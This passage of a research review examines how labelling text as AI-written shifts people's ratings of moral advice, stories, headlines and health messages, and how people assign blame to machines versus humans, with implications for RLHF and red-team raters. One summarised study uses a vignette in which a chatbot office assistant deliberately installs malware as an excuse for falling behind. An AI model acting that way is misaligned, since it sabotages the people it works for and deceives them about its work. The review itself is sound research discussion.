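However, the advice in the first study had so little influence overall that its source could not have made much difference. The recommended option was chosen at random, so a participant who ignored the advice would still have matched it about half the time. Participants matched the AI's advice 54.8% of the time and the expert's 54.1%.

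In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot assistant or a human one, then asked how they would trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in a war. After the assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

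An AI label may also change the advice people expect. Wolff cites Myers and Everett (2025) as finding that people expect AI to favour utilitarian choices. Unlike Dillion and colleagues, Myers and Everett varied whether the advisor was a human or an AI. Their participants trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones and were wary of utilitarian advisors of either kind. If people generally expect utilitarian advice from AI and dislike advisors who give it, an AI label could lower ratings most for advice that already sounds calculating. But Myers and Everett measured trust in the advisor, and the other experiments show that people can follow advice from a source they do not much respect.

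### Why people follow advice that they mark down

The bridge experiment shows this split within a single group of people. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated ChatGPT's moral authority at 2.28 on average and the moral advisor's at 2.91, yet they followed advice from the two to a similar extent. Krügel and colleagues argue that choosing between killing one person and letting five die is so difficult that people want relief from the decision, and almost any recommendation provides it.

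Advice can also settle a choice without earning a high rating. Suppose a participant who can't decide whether to push the stranger would follow the same advice from either a philosopher or a chatbot, but would rate it 5 out of 7 from the philosopher and 4 from the chatbot. A study that recorded only the participant's choice would miss this difference. Ratings also let people express opinions that don't affect what they do next, such as the view that machines shouldn't give moral advice.

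A large British experiment outside moral advice found the same separation. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 adults a news article about a universal basic income. About half saw a label at the end identifying the article as generated by ChatGPT. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on support for it.

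People sometimes rate moral advice higher when they think it came from an AI. Among participants who followed the advice in the bridge experiment, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral advisor. For advice that included an argument, the average ratings were 4.31 out of 6 with the ChatGPT label and 3.79 with the moral advisor label, although the wording was identical. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people justify their decision afterwards, and that those who followed a chatbot have to say the advice itself made sense because they can't cite its standing, as they could with a moral advisor.

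This explanation is plausible, but the comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. If people followed ChatGPT's advice only when they found it especially convincing, those who followed it would rate it higher even if they didn't justify their choice afterwards. The gap was much smaller among all participants (3.95 versus 3.76), which suggests that selection explains a good part of the gap among those who followed the advice.

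Osborne and Bailey suggest that people may grudgingly follow AI advice they have marked down, because the advice is good. They did not observe whether anyone followed the dating advice, but participants who saw the ChatGPT label were also less willing to recommend it to others, by 0.40 points out of 7. Preference data record raters' scores and choices between texts, not what raters later do. So the finding that people follow an AI's moral advice about as readily as a person's gives little reason to expect them to rate the two equally.

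### Fiction, health messages, headlines and science posts

The label effect on moral advice is modest, and experiments on other kinds of writing have found effects of varying size. The weakest result comes from short fiction. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words and showed each participant one of them. Some participants saw a label naming a human writer, some saw one naming Claude, and some saw no label. On an index of creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories averaged 4.72 out of 7 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, which was not a significant difference.

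The labels did change how much work readers thought had gone into the stories. Among the 234 who gave a usable estimate, a typical reader thought that the human author had spent about two and a half hours writing and refining the story, and that Claude had spent six minutes. Readers who imagined more effort also enjoyed the story more, whichever label they saw. Such a large difference in supposed effort had surprisingly little effect on the ratings, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With about 80 readers per label, the 0.20-point difference in ratings has a margin of error of about 0.44 points, so a shift as large as the one in The Ethicist experiment would fit these data.

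Lim and Schmälzle (2023), in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, found that disclosing the source had a very small effect on ratings of health messages. They showed 142 young adults 15 tweets against vaping and 15 messages on the same subject by Bloom, an open language model. Without labels, the AI's messages scored 4.31 out of 5 for effectiveness and the tweets 4.18. When the messages were accurately labeled by source, the scores were 4.23 and 4.21. This narrowing of the gap was statistically significant, but disclosure did not significantly change how participants ranked the messages from best to worst.

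Studies of news headlines give clearer results, partly because their samples are much larger. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether they were written by people or ChatGPT. In the first experiment, the AI label lowered ratings by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for a "False" label.

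Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people in China to rate eight science posts about food and disease, all written by GPT-4. Half were accurate, and half repeated rumours that experts had debunked. A red warning that software had detected AI writing lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points out of 5, but raised the credibility of the false ones. This is a source-by-content interaction, meaning the warning's effect depends on what the text says.

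Lin and Zhang suggest that people see AI as objective, which lends authority to false claims, but also as cold, which counts against careful explanations. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require readers to hold any particular view of AI, is that the warning made them less sure of their own judgment. The team had chosen accurate posts that earlier readers rated above 3.5 and false ones rated between 1.5 and 2.5. If uncertain readers move towards the middle of the scale, ratings of the accurate posts will fall and ratings of the false ones will rise.

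If labels affected moral advice in the same way, good and bad advice would get more similar ratings. Altay and Gilardi did not find this pattern with headlines, and the experiments on The Ethicist, dating and the bridge did not compare good advice with clearly bad advice. A labelling team therefore can't infer from the average penalty on decent advice how an AI label affects ratings of bad advice.

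### Attitudes to AI

People's responses to an AI label tend to depend on how they feel about AI. In the fiction experiment, readers who were one standard deviation more positive about AI were 1.17 points more willing to recommend a story with the AI label and 0.39 points more willing to recommend one with the human label. Readers with a low opinion of AI preferred the story when they thought a person had written it, while readers with a high opinion showed no such preference. An average label effect near zero may therefore hide a penalty from some readers.

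The science posts show a similar pattern. Readers who were more negative about AI lowered their ratings of accurate posts more when they saw the warning. The warning also raised their ratings of false posts less, though only for one of the two topics. When participants in Wolff's third study received conflicting advice from an AI and a human, those who were more accepting of AI were more likely to follow the AI.

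The results for health messages are less clear. In a second experiment with 183 adults, Lim and Schmälzle found that disclosing the source tended to raise the ratings given by people with mild views on AI and lower those given by people with strongly negative views. But this happened for both human tweets and AI messages, and most of the individual differences were not significant. A general dislike of AI cannot easily explain why someone would rate a tweet lower after learning that a person wrote it. Perhaps the labels made sceptical readers more critical of everything in the survey.

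Several of these teams measured attitudes toward AI after participants had rated the texts. Reading labelled messages could affect how people then answer questions about AI, so some of the relationship may exist because the task influenced attitudes. People who like AI also differ from people who don't in age, education and other ways. None of these experiments changed people's attitudes to test whether the label effect changed too.

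How much readers know about AI also seems to affect how they react to disclosure. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people in Japan for their impression of a text's author before and after they read that AI had produced some share of the text. Disclosure lowered their opinion of the author's trustworthiness, care, competence and likability, most of all in social and interpersonal writing such as a letter of thanks. Participants who knew more about AI were more forgiving. However, participants were rating a person who used AI, and they may have marked that person down for lacking a sincerity they would not expect of a chatbot answering under its own name.

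A short explanation can change the effect of an AI label. In the British experiment, half the participants first read a brief description of generative AI and how people use it to produce news. The label lowered perceived accuracy less in this group, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The label had no effect on people who read that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. It lowered ratings when they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and also when they read no explanation, apparently because people assume full automation by default.

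Experienced raters probably know more about AI than the average survey participant, which should make them more tolerant of its writing. But they also know that no human wrote a chatbot's response, and that belief made people sceptical of headlines. A labelling team would have to test its own raters to find out which effect is stronger.

### A penalty for AI or a bonus for humans

Ratings under an AI label and a human label could differ because people mark AI text down or because they mark human text up. Researchers call the first explanation algorithm aversion. Zhang and Gosline (2023) argued for the second in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, a study of advertising and campaign texts. Participants rated a text higher when they knew a human expert had written it, but knowing that AI was involved did not lower their ratings.

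Favouritism towards humans and a penalty for AI would affect preference data differently. Raters in ordinary labelling tasks see only AI responses, so favouritism towards humans would affect their ratings only if a team added human-written answers for comparison. A penalty for AI could lower the absolute ratings of every response, but it would often leave pairwise preferences unchanged because both responses would lose about the same amount.

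Researchers can separate the two explanations only if they include a condition with no label. Osborne and Bailey did not have one, so their experiment shows that the dating advice scored lower under ChatGPT's name than under a worker's, but not whether ChatGPT's name lowered the ratings or the worker's name raised them. The other experiments allow at least part of the comparison.

| Experiment | Scale | AI label compared with no label | Human label compared with no label |
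|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues, moral advice | 1 to 7 | −0.15 | +0.24 |
| Lim and Schmälzle, health messages (first study) | 1 to 5 | −0.08 | +0.03 |
| Todasco and Cesare, fiction | 1 to 7 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Altay and Gilardi, headlines (first study) | 1 to 6 | −0.17 | Not tested |
| Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, news article | 1 to 5 | −0.16 | Not tested |

The two experiments with the largest samples found a significant penalty for AI text, so favouritism towards humans cannot fully explain the effect of disclosure. Lim and Schmälzle also describe an experiment by Karinshak and colleagues (2023) on vaccination messages, in which an AI label lowered ratings compared with no label. In The Ethicist experiment, more of the shift came from the rise in Appiah's ratings than from the fall in GPT-4's, which was not significant by itself. That looks more like favouritism, or like respect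 for a well-known columnist. In the fiction experiment, stories with either label were rated higher than unlabelled ones, but those differences were not significant either. The unlabelled stories also lacked an author line, and readers may prefer a story with a named author.

A condition with no label isn't fully neutral, because readers still guess who wrote the text. Suppose a reader rates a text 0.39 points lower when certain that an AI wrote it, and lowers the rating proportionately when unsure. If the reader thinks there is a 60% chance that an unlabelled text comes from an AI, its rating is already 0.23 points lower. An AI label lowers the rating by the remaining 0.16, while a human label removes the suspicion and raises it by 0.23. These figures almost match the fall of 0.15 and the rise of 0.24 in The Ethicist experiment, even though this reader only dislikes AI authorship and has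 no particular preference for human authors.

Some level of suspicion will fit any fall and rise of this kind, so the match is no evidence that the participants reasoned this way. To test this explanation, Meincke and colleagues would have needed to know who readers thought had written the unlabelled advice. But the example shows that a higher rating under a human label does not establish favouritism. The more strongly readers already suspect an AI, the less an AI label can lower their ratings and the more a human label can raise them. As people come to expect AI writing everywhere, experiments could increasingly seem to show favouritism towards humans even if attitudes to AI do not change.

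Researchers could test this by changing what readers expect. They could tell one group that people wrote nearly all the texts in the survey, tell another that AI wrote nearly all of them, and then label only some of the texts. If dislike of AI explains both patterns, the AI label should account for most of the change in ratings in the group that expects human authors, and the human label should account for most of it in the group that expects AI. If people favour human authors, a human label should raise ratings even among readers who already assumed a person wrote the text.

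## Harmful responses: severity, wrongness and blame

The disclosure experiments mostly used decent advice, harmless stories and ordinary news, whereas red-teaming raters read insults, threats and advice that could kill someone. These raters often give each response a severity score, an absolute rating of how harmful it is. Two raters who both give a response a 3 may have answered different questions, and knowing that a machine wrote it could push their answers in opposite directions.

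### Four questions behind one score

A woman posts a holiday photo and gets the reply "You look like an overweight bulldog." A man writes that he has chest pain spreading down his left arm and is told that it is heartburn and he should take an antacid and go to bed. A rater could judge how much harm each reply might do, how wrong it was to write, how much its author is to blame, or whether an AI system should be allowed to produce it.

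Suppose people wrote both replies. The insult will probably do limited harm, but it was plainly wrong, and its author meant to hurt. The heartburn advice could kill the man. But if it came from a neighbour who believed it, many raters would call it careless rather than cruel, and might blame the neighbour less than the person who wrote the insult. The question of whether the neighbour was allowed to give the advice hardly arises, because neighbours don't need a licence to give opinions about chest pain.

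Suppose a chatbot wrote the same words. The advice is about as dangerous if the man trusts the chatbot as much as he trusts his neighbour. Blame is harder to assign, because a rater may think the chatbot meant nothing by the insult and blame the company that built it, or nobody. Whether to permit the response matters much more, because the company can change what its chatbot tells everyone, and the same bad advice could reach thousands of people with chest pain. On a scale from 0 to 4, a rater thinking about the chatbot's blame might give the heartburn advice a 1, while a rater thinking about harm or permission might give it a 4.

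*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes similar distinctions from moral psychology. People judge whether an act is permissible by comparing it with a rule, and whether it is wrong by applying such rules to what somebody did intentionally. Judgments of blame draw on the most information, including the amount of harm, the agent's intentions and reasons, and whether the agent could have prevented the outcome. A rater can estimate harm while largely ignoring the author, so a source label would probably affect estimates of harm least and blame most.

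### Sacrificing one person to save several

In most research comparing humans and machines, participants judge acts rather than texts. They read a vignette, a short story in which a person or a machine does something. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, ran two online experiments with 316 people, who judged an agent that could sacrifice one person to save four. Participants expected the sacrifice more from a robot than from a human. As Zhang and colleagues summarise the results, participants also found the sacrifice more permissible for a robot, and far fewer called it wrong when a robot made it. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for holding back, but blamed the robot almost equally for either choice.

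Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found a sharper contrast in three further studies of the same dilemma. People blamed robots more for doing nothing and humans more for acting. If raters think about chatbots the same way, they may blame a chatbot more than a cautious person for refusing to help in an emergency.

Other researchers have not found this difference. According to Zhang and colleagues, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found that judgments of wrongness did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a robot, or on whether it acted.

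Zhang and colleagues then ran three experiments of their own, using scales from 0 to 100. In the first, 195 students read about a railway worker or an AI program that could divert a trolley from five people towards one. They blamed the program more than the worker (44 to 32) and rated its behaviour as less moral, whether or not it diverted the trolley. Ratings of wrongness and permissibility did not differ significantly between the two agents. In the second experiment, the agent could save the five only by pushing somebody off a footbridge. The 194 students rated pushing as more wrong than not pushing (65 to 39), and whether the agent was a human or an AI made no reliable difference.

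In the third experiment, 236 students read both stories. The gap in blame over the trolley shrank from 12 points to less than 4. Permissibility, which had not differed the first time, was now rated lower for the program (50) than for the worker (59). Zhang and colleagues consider the results consistent across experiments, but a different measure separated humans from AI each time, which weakens the evidence for both differences.

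They suggest, but did not test, that pushing somebody to their death provokes such a strong emotional reaction that people pay little attention to who did it. If this also holds for text, authorship would matter least for the most shocking responses and most for mild or debatable ones, where raters already disagree.

### Motives and outcomes

People are less ready to see malice or prejudice behind a harmful act when a machine commits it than when a person does. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, described a technology company that hired almost no women because either a human resources specialist or an algorithm had rated women's applications low. In the second study, 770 people reported average outrage of 61 out of 100 at the algorithm's actions and 73 at the specialist's. They also rated the algorithm as less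 motivated by prejudice (59, against 75 for the specialist), and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage.

The team had enlarged the sample after the first 240 participants gave an inconclusive result, and adding participants in this way can make a chance finding more likely. But five further studies, covering discrimination by race, age and gender, also found less outrage at algorithms. The gaps ranged from about a quarter to four fifths of a standard deviation.

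Their third study shows that the answer can be very different when the question is about permission. Before hearing about any discrimination, participants thought it less acceptable for an algorithm to screen applications (57) than for a specialist (73). They were also more outraged at the company that used an algorithm (24) than at the one that used a specialist (11). Learning of the discrimination then raised outrage less for the algorithm than for the specialist, and outrage at the two companies ended up about the same.

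Bigman and colleagues also surveyed 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms. The employees were slightly less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a person (6.16 versus 6.60 out of 7). The gap appeared among people who said they knew at least an average amount about AI, but not among those who knew least. Knowing more about AI may not protect raters from this effect.

People sometimes attribute bad motives to algorithms. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 people, in which participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so a disagreement between rival laboratories is unlikely to explain the difference in results. Publicity about biased algorithms may have changed what people expect from them, or the results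 may depend on details of the story.

*Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) contains the closest comparison to the bulldog insult. It uses pairs of scenarios about wrongs such as harm, unfairness and betrayal. In one pair, either a weight-loss kiosk or the worker at the kiosk comments on how fat a woman looks in her jeans. The 281 participants in the second study each judged six scenarios, all with human wrongdoers or all with artificial ones.

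Across all scenarios, participants rated the human acts only slightly more wrong than the machines' acts (3.56 against 3.41 on a five-point scale), but they blamed the humans far more (3.88 against 2.34). They considered 82% of the human acts intentional, but only 44% of the machines' acts. This fits the expectation that authorship affects blame more than wrongness, although for the harmful acts alone, participants also rated the human versions significantly more wrong.

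Maninger and Shank conclude that people blame machines and humans about equally for direct harm. But they first adjusted for how intentional and wrong the act seemed and how much the actor could have changed the outcome. People generally think machines have less intention and less control, so the adjustment removes much of what makes them blame machines less. A rater reporting how much blame the kiosk deserves would make no such adjustment.

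*How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022), a study of real-world wrongs, found that people saw AI as programmed and therefore as not intending the result. They saw humans as either fully responsible or innocently mistaken. They would see whoever wrote the bulldog insult as fully responsible and the well-meaning neighbour as innocently mistaken, so replacing the person with a chatbot should reduce blame more for the insult than for the advice.

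Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) reached a broader conclusion from more than 80 randomised experiments. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) summarises their work as showing that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, an insult that was meant to wound but did little damage would seem worse from a person, while well-meant advice that killed somebody would seem worse from a chatbot, because good intentions would do less to excuse the chatbot.

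Some researchers have found that people apply the same standards to humans and machines. In *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), 628 people across three studies read about accidents and errors in driving, medicine and military operations, where a human and a machine had each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of which was the machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

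Judging a human and a machine in the same story may encourage people to treat them alike. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bigman and colleagues still found a small gap when participants evaluated two discriminating companies side by side. The company that used an algorithm received a negative rating of 54, and the one that used a person received 60. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz concluded from three studies of a national security dilemma that people apply the same norms to artificial agents and humans but blame them to different degrees.

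### Apparent minds and blame that spreads

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind. This is relevant to chatbots, which may have a name, a friendly manner and a habit of writing "I feel". In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that either put high-status people first for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. Some read a version that described the AI as a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee, hiking and *Star Wars*. They blamed the AI more than people who read the plain version did (3.03 against 2.36 out of 7), but they did not blame the programmers, the company or the government any less.

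In another experiment, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and 101 people divided the responsibility between the AI and the people behind it. They assigned 10% to an AI called Tony who played the guitar and 6% to one with no personality. This difference was significant at the usual threshold only because Joo used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Their ratings of the harm did not differ significantly, as one would expect if raters can judge harm without thinking much about the author, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

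These experiments included no human wrongdoer, so they can't show whether people would blame a lifelike chatbot as much as they would blame a person. They do suggest that raters could score the same insult differently depending on whether the chatbot had a vivid persona. A comparison of two AI systems might therefore reflect differences in personality as well as in harmfulness.

People may also hold one AI's behaviour against other AIs. In Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), *The AI Double Standard*, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with work. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally. After the sabotage, the human assistant averaged 5.30 out of 7 and the chatbot 4.53. Manoli and colleagues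 say the chatbot was judged more harshly, but by these averages the human was.

The sabotage also damaged the reputation of chatbot assistants and human assistants in general. Higher ratings were worse. Ratings of chatbot assistants were 3.93 after the sabotage and 2.74 after ordinary behaviour; for human assistants, they were 3.49 and 2.67. The increase did not differ significantly between the two groups. In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. Misconduct by one AI made people think worse of AIs in general, but misconduct by one human did not have this effect on their view of humanity.

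A rater who reads a vicious response early in a session might therefore expect worse from every later response, even one from a different model. Manoli and colleagues measured beliefs about character, not ratings of further texts, so it is unclear whether those expectations would raise severity scores. The next insult might instead seem mild by comparison. Randomising the order of responses would stop either effect from consistently favouring one system, but would not remove it from the scores.

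### How one label can raise and lower severity scores

If raters treat severity as a measure of blame and excuse machines for lacking bad motives, an AI label will tend to lower their severity scores. If they ask whether a machine should be doing this at all, the label will tend to raise their scores. The average effect then depends on how many raters take each approach.

Suppose an AI label lowers scores by 0.6 points among raters who think about blame and raises them by 0.4 among raters who think about permission.

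| Raters thinking about blame | Raters thinking about permission | Average label effect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | −0.40 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.00 |
| 20% | 80% | +0.20 |

In the middle row, the average effect is zero, although the label changed every rater's score. The label would also have moved the two groups a full point apart or closer together, depending on where they started. If a team replaced its raters or reworded its question, the average effect could change direction without any change in how people feel about AI. A half-point shift can matter because it may determine whether a response counts as a failure.

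The type of text matters too. An insult depends heavily on malice, which people tend not to see in machines, while bad medical advice can be dangerous without it. A set of test prompts made up mostly of insults could therefore show a different label effect from one made up mostly of dangerous advice, even with the same raters.

### From acts in stories to words on a page

The experiments on blame describe events that have already happened, such as women losing the chance of a job or a child watching violent videos. In a red-teaming transcript, usually nobody has been harmed, and a user who was insulted may have been trying to provoke the insult. A rater has to imagine who else might read the response and what they would do. If people judge machines by outcomes, their judgment of a chatbot's response will depend on which outcome they imagine.

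The human and machine versions of a vignette also have to differ in more than the name of the wrongdoer. In the bulldog scenario from Maninger and Shank's second study, a person tells a woman that she looks like an overweight bulldog in a photo. In the machine version, an image-labelling website identifies her selfie as an overweight bulldog. The website's label could be a classification error, whereas the person's remark is clearly an insult. Some of the difference in blame across such pairs may come from changes like this one, a problem that experiments on the label effect avoid.

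*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants read a message from someone who was upset about criticism at a meeting and blamed the recipient's suggestions for it. Some participants also saw a label saying that parts of the message had been written with AI help. The researchers concluded that people learn less about a sender's moral character from labeled messages. But the study measured judgments of a human sender who had used AI, not the severity of a chatbot's own words, and the message was only mildly hostile.

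No published experiment appears to compare raters' severity scores for the same harmful text under an AI label and a human label. Festor and colleagues have already used this design for advice about break-ups. So far, research on acts and on harmless texts supports several conflicting predictions.

| What people might do | Severity of the insult under an AI label | Severity of the heartburn advice under an AI label |
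|---|---|---|
| Excuse machines because they lack bad motives | Lower | Little change |
| Judge machines by outcomes and humans by intentions | Lower if the insult does little damage | Higher |
| Object to machines doing certain jobs | Little change or slightly higher | Higher |
| Apply the same norms to both | No change | No change |
| Mark down anything labelled as AI | Higher | Higher |

The last prediction draws on work with harmless texts. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, asked people to compare rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. Participants could not tell human from AI texts without labels, but they preferred those labelled "Human Generated" by more than 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. A general dislike of text labelled as AI-generated might make a harmful text seem worse too, or it might have little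 effect once the text is so bad that quality hardly matters.

The insult would be especially useful for testing these ideas because they predict that an AI label would shift its score in different directions. If the label lowered the insult's score but raised the score of the heartburn advice, a general dislike of AI could not explain the result. That source-by-content interaction would be expected if people judge machines by outcomes.

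Even a rater who thinks only about harm can't ignore the author completely, because the danger of bad advice depends on whether people believe it. AI labels made headlines less believable in Altay and Gilardi's experiments but made false science posts more believable in Lin and Zhang's, so a label could make people less or more likely to act on the heartburn advice. Some people also become very attached to chatbots. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes two American teenagers who died by suicide in 2024 and 2025 after forming intense emotional bonds with chatbots and telling them about suicidal thoughts. A rater judging the danger of the heartburn advice has to guess how much the man with chest pain would trust it, because a transcript rarely contains that information.

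## When authorship should count, and what rater instructions say

Researchers who find a label effect often call it a bias, which implies that the raters got something wrong. If identical texts have the same moral merit, and ratings should track merit, then a rater who gives the same words a 6 under one name and a 5 under another has made at least one mistake.

The argument works well for impersonal reasoning. Suppose a response explains that theft is wrong because it deprives people of things they depend on, and because nobody can plan ahead if others are free to take their belongings. Readers can check each step without knowing anything about the author. Someone who couldn't follow the reasoning might sensibly rely on the author's reputation, but a rater's job is to assess the reasoning.

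Readers seem able to weigh impersonal arguments without much regard to their source. In an experiment from *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated case for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, although 92% of the participants who saw one believed it. But the experiment measured persuasion rather than ratings, and people sometimes follow an AI's advice while giving it a lower rating.

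### Words that depend on their author

A user tells a chatbot about a father's death, and the reply includes the sentence "I lost my father too." The sentence is false from a chatbot, but from a friend whose father has died it would be true and offer some company in grief. A rater who cares about honesty has to score the two replies differently, even though their text is identical. This need not reflect bias against AI, because the source label matters here only as evidence of whether the sentence is true. A friend whose father was alive would deserve an equally low score, or a lower one for lying on purpose.

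An apology is harder to judge. When a pharmacist says "I'm sorry I gave you the wrong dose", they accept responsibility and imply that the mistake won't happen again. A chatbot can correct its mistake, but it is doubtful that it can accept responsibility. One rater may therefore find its apology hollow, while another may hear a polite convention, like a recorded apology for a late train, and not object. Both reactions are reasonable, but only the first produces a label effect.

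Whether a response should say "I love you" depends on the consequences as well as the truth of the statement. A lonely user may make major life changes because of it, and a chatbot can't keep the commitment the words normally imply. But the words can also do harm when a person writes them. They mean something different coming from a husband than from a stranger who has been following the user home, so a rater would need to know much more than whether the author was a person.

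Whether a human or an AI wrote "I've checked this against the leaflet" matters less than it first appears. A chatbot that can search the web may have checked, while a human adviser may not have. A rater who marks the sentence down because an AI wrote it is using the label in place of a record of what the system did. That was a fair guess when chatbots could only produce text, but it is a poor one for systems that can look things up.

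These cases suggest a narrower premise. Identical texts have the same merit when changing the author would not change whether their claims are true, what the words do (such as promise or apologise), or what is likely to happen to the reader. If a text meets all three conditions, a label effect on its ratings is an error. The explanation of theft meets these conditions, at least for readers who can follow it.

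Many responses contain both kinds of material. A reply to the grieving user might offer four paragraphs of sound advice and one false sentence about a dead father. Raters can fairly deduct points for that sentence, but not think less of the advice around it. A team could separate the two effects by removing the sentence and having new raters score the rest under each label. Any remaining label effect would be hard to defend.

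### First-person poems and assisted apologies

If raters respond to differences like these, an AI label should lower ratings most for writing that draws on personal experience. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) tested this in *Art-ificial Intelligence* with poems about impermanence, regret and memory. ChatGPT wrote two versions of each poem, one in the first person and one in the third, that were otherwise almost the same. The team showed each of 1,342 Americans one poem, attributed either to ChatGPT or to "a poet".

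The ChatGPT label lowered ratings of creativity, quality and enjoyment by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations, and first-person poems appeared to account for most of the drop. In an earlier experiment with 1,383 people, the label made no overall difference to ratings of short pieces about the moon landing, the *Mona Lisa* and Amelia Earhart's disappearance. Raj and colleagues suggested that people object to AI writing when it imitates distinctly human experience.

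The evidence for that was weak, because the gap between first-person and third-person poems was statistically significant only for enjoyment, and later results have weakened it further. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* includes the poem test among its 16 experiments, which involved 27,491 people in all. According to the paper's *Online Appendix*, the team repeated the comparison with prose stories and 2,753 people. The AI label lowered all three ratings, but there was only a hint that enjoyment fell more for first-person stories, and no sign that creativity or quality did. The label also didn't consistently lower ratings more for stories about human beings than for stories about animals, aliens or robots.

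The penalty was much better supported than the explanation. It appeared in most of the 16 experiments, including one in which labeling prize-winning human stories as AI-written lowered their appeal by 0.39 points. Todasco and Cesare found no reliable penalty for short fiction, but their experiment may have been too small to detect one. Raters therefore seem to mark down AI writing fairly generally, not just when it claims to draw on a human life.

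Poems are also an imperfect test of the principle. Readers know that the "I" in a poem may be invented, so a first-person poem by a machine needn't contain a false claim. A better experiment would use two replies to the grieving user, one containing "I lost my father too" and the other "Many people who lose a father feel this way". Raters would be reacting to the false claim if an AI label lowered only the first reply's score, and to AI authorship itself if the label lowered both scores equally.

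*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* provides better evidence on apologies. In two studies, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues asked people to imagine a message from a friend called John after a community event. The 119 participants in the first study rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did. The researchers divided the warm person's rating by the sum of the two ratings. For example, ratings of 9 for a warm person and 3 for a cold one give 0.75, which suggests a warm sender, while 0.5 means that the message is no evidence either way.

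John's apology scored 0.75 on average without a label and 0.50 with a note that AI had helped write it. A message in which John blamed the participant rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the same note, although that change was not significant by itself. The second study, with 280 people, used a seven-point scale to measure how warm John seemed.

| Message from John | No label | "Written with the help of AI" |
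|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drops for thanks and apologies were significant, but the small rises for boasting and blame were not. A simple dislike of AI would have lowered all four. The pattern makes more sense if people treat thanks and apologies as evidence about the sender, and give that evidence less weight when the sender had help. If an apology loses much of its value when a machine helps write it, raters could reasonably value one with no person behind it even less.

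However, participants were judging John's character, not the text. They also rated John as less competent when the message carried the AI label (4.09 against 4.70), and this penalty did not differ reliably across the four kinds of message. The experiment therefore found both a broad penalty and a more selective one. In ordinary rating work, a single score would mix the two.

### Three jobs a rater might be doing

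A rating that misjudges a text may still suit the developer's purpose. Opinion pollsters want to record people's views even when those views are mistaken. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence, or exercising authority on behalf of the public. Coyne does not apply these roles to source labels, but they lead to different verdicts on whether a label effect makes a rating wrong.

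A rater who extends the designers' judgment tries to answer as the designers would if they had time to read everything. Ouyang and colleagues took this view when they trained InstructGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off when choosing labellers. A label effect is then correct if the designers share it. If the designers don't share it, the effect is noise when raters stray from the designers' judgment in different directions and bias when they all stray in the same direction.

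The designers also know that an AI wrote the responses. If they unknowingly mark down moral advice because it came from a machine, their reference answers will contain that penalty, and the raters who reproduce it will look the most accurate. Comparing raters with designers can't reveal a bias they share. To avoid this, the designers would have to decide in advance which kinds of text should be judged partly by who wrote them, or write their reference answers without knowing the source.

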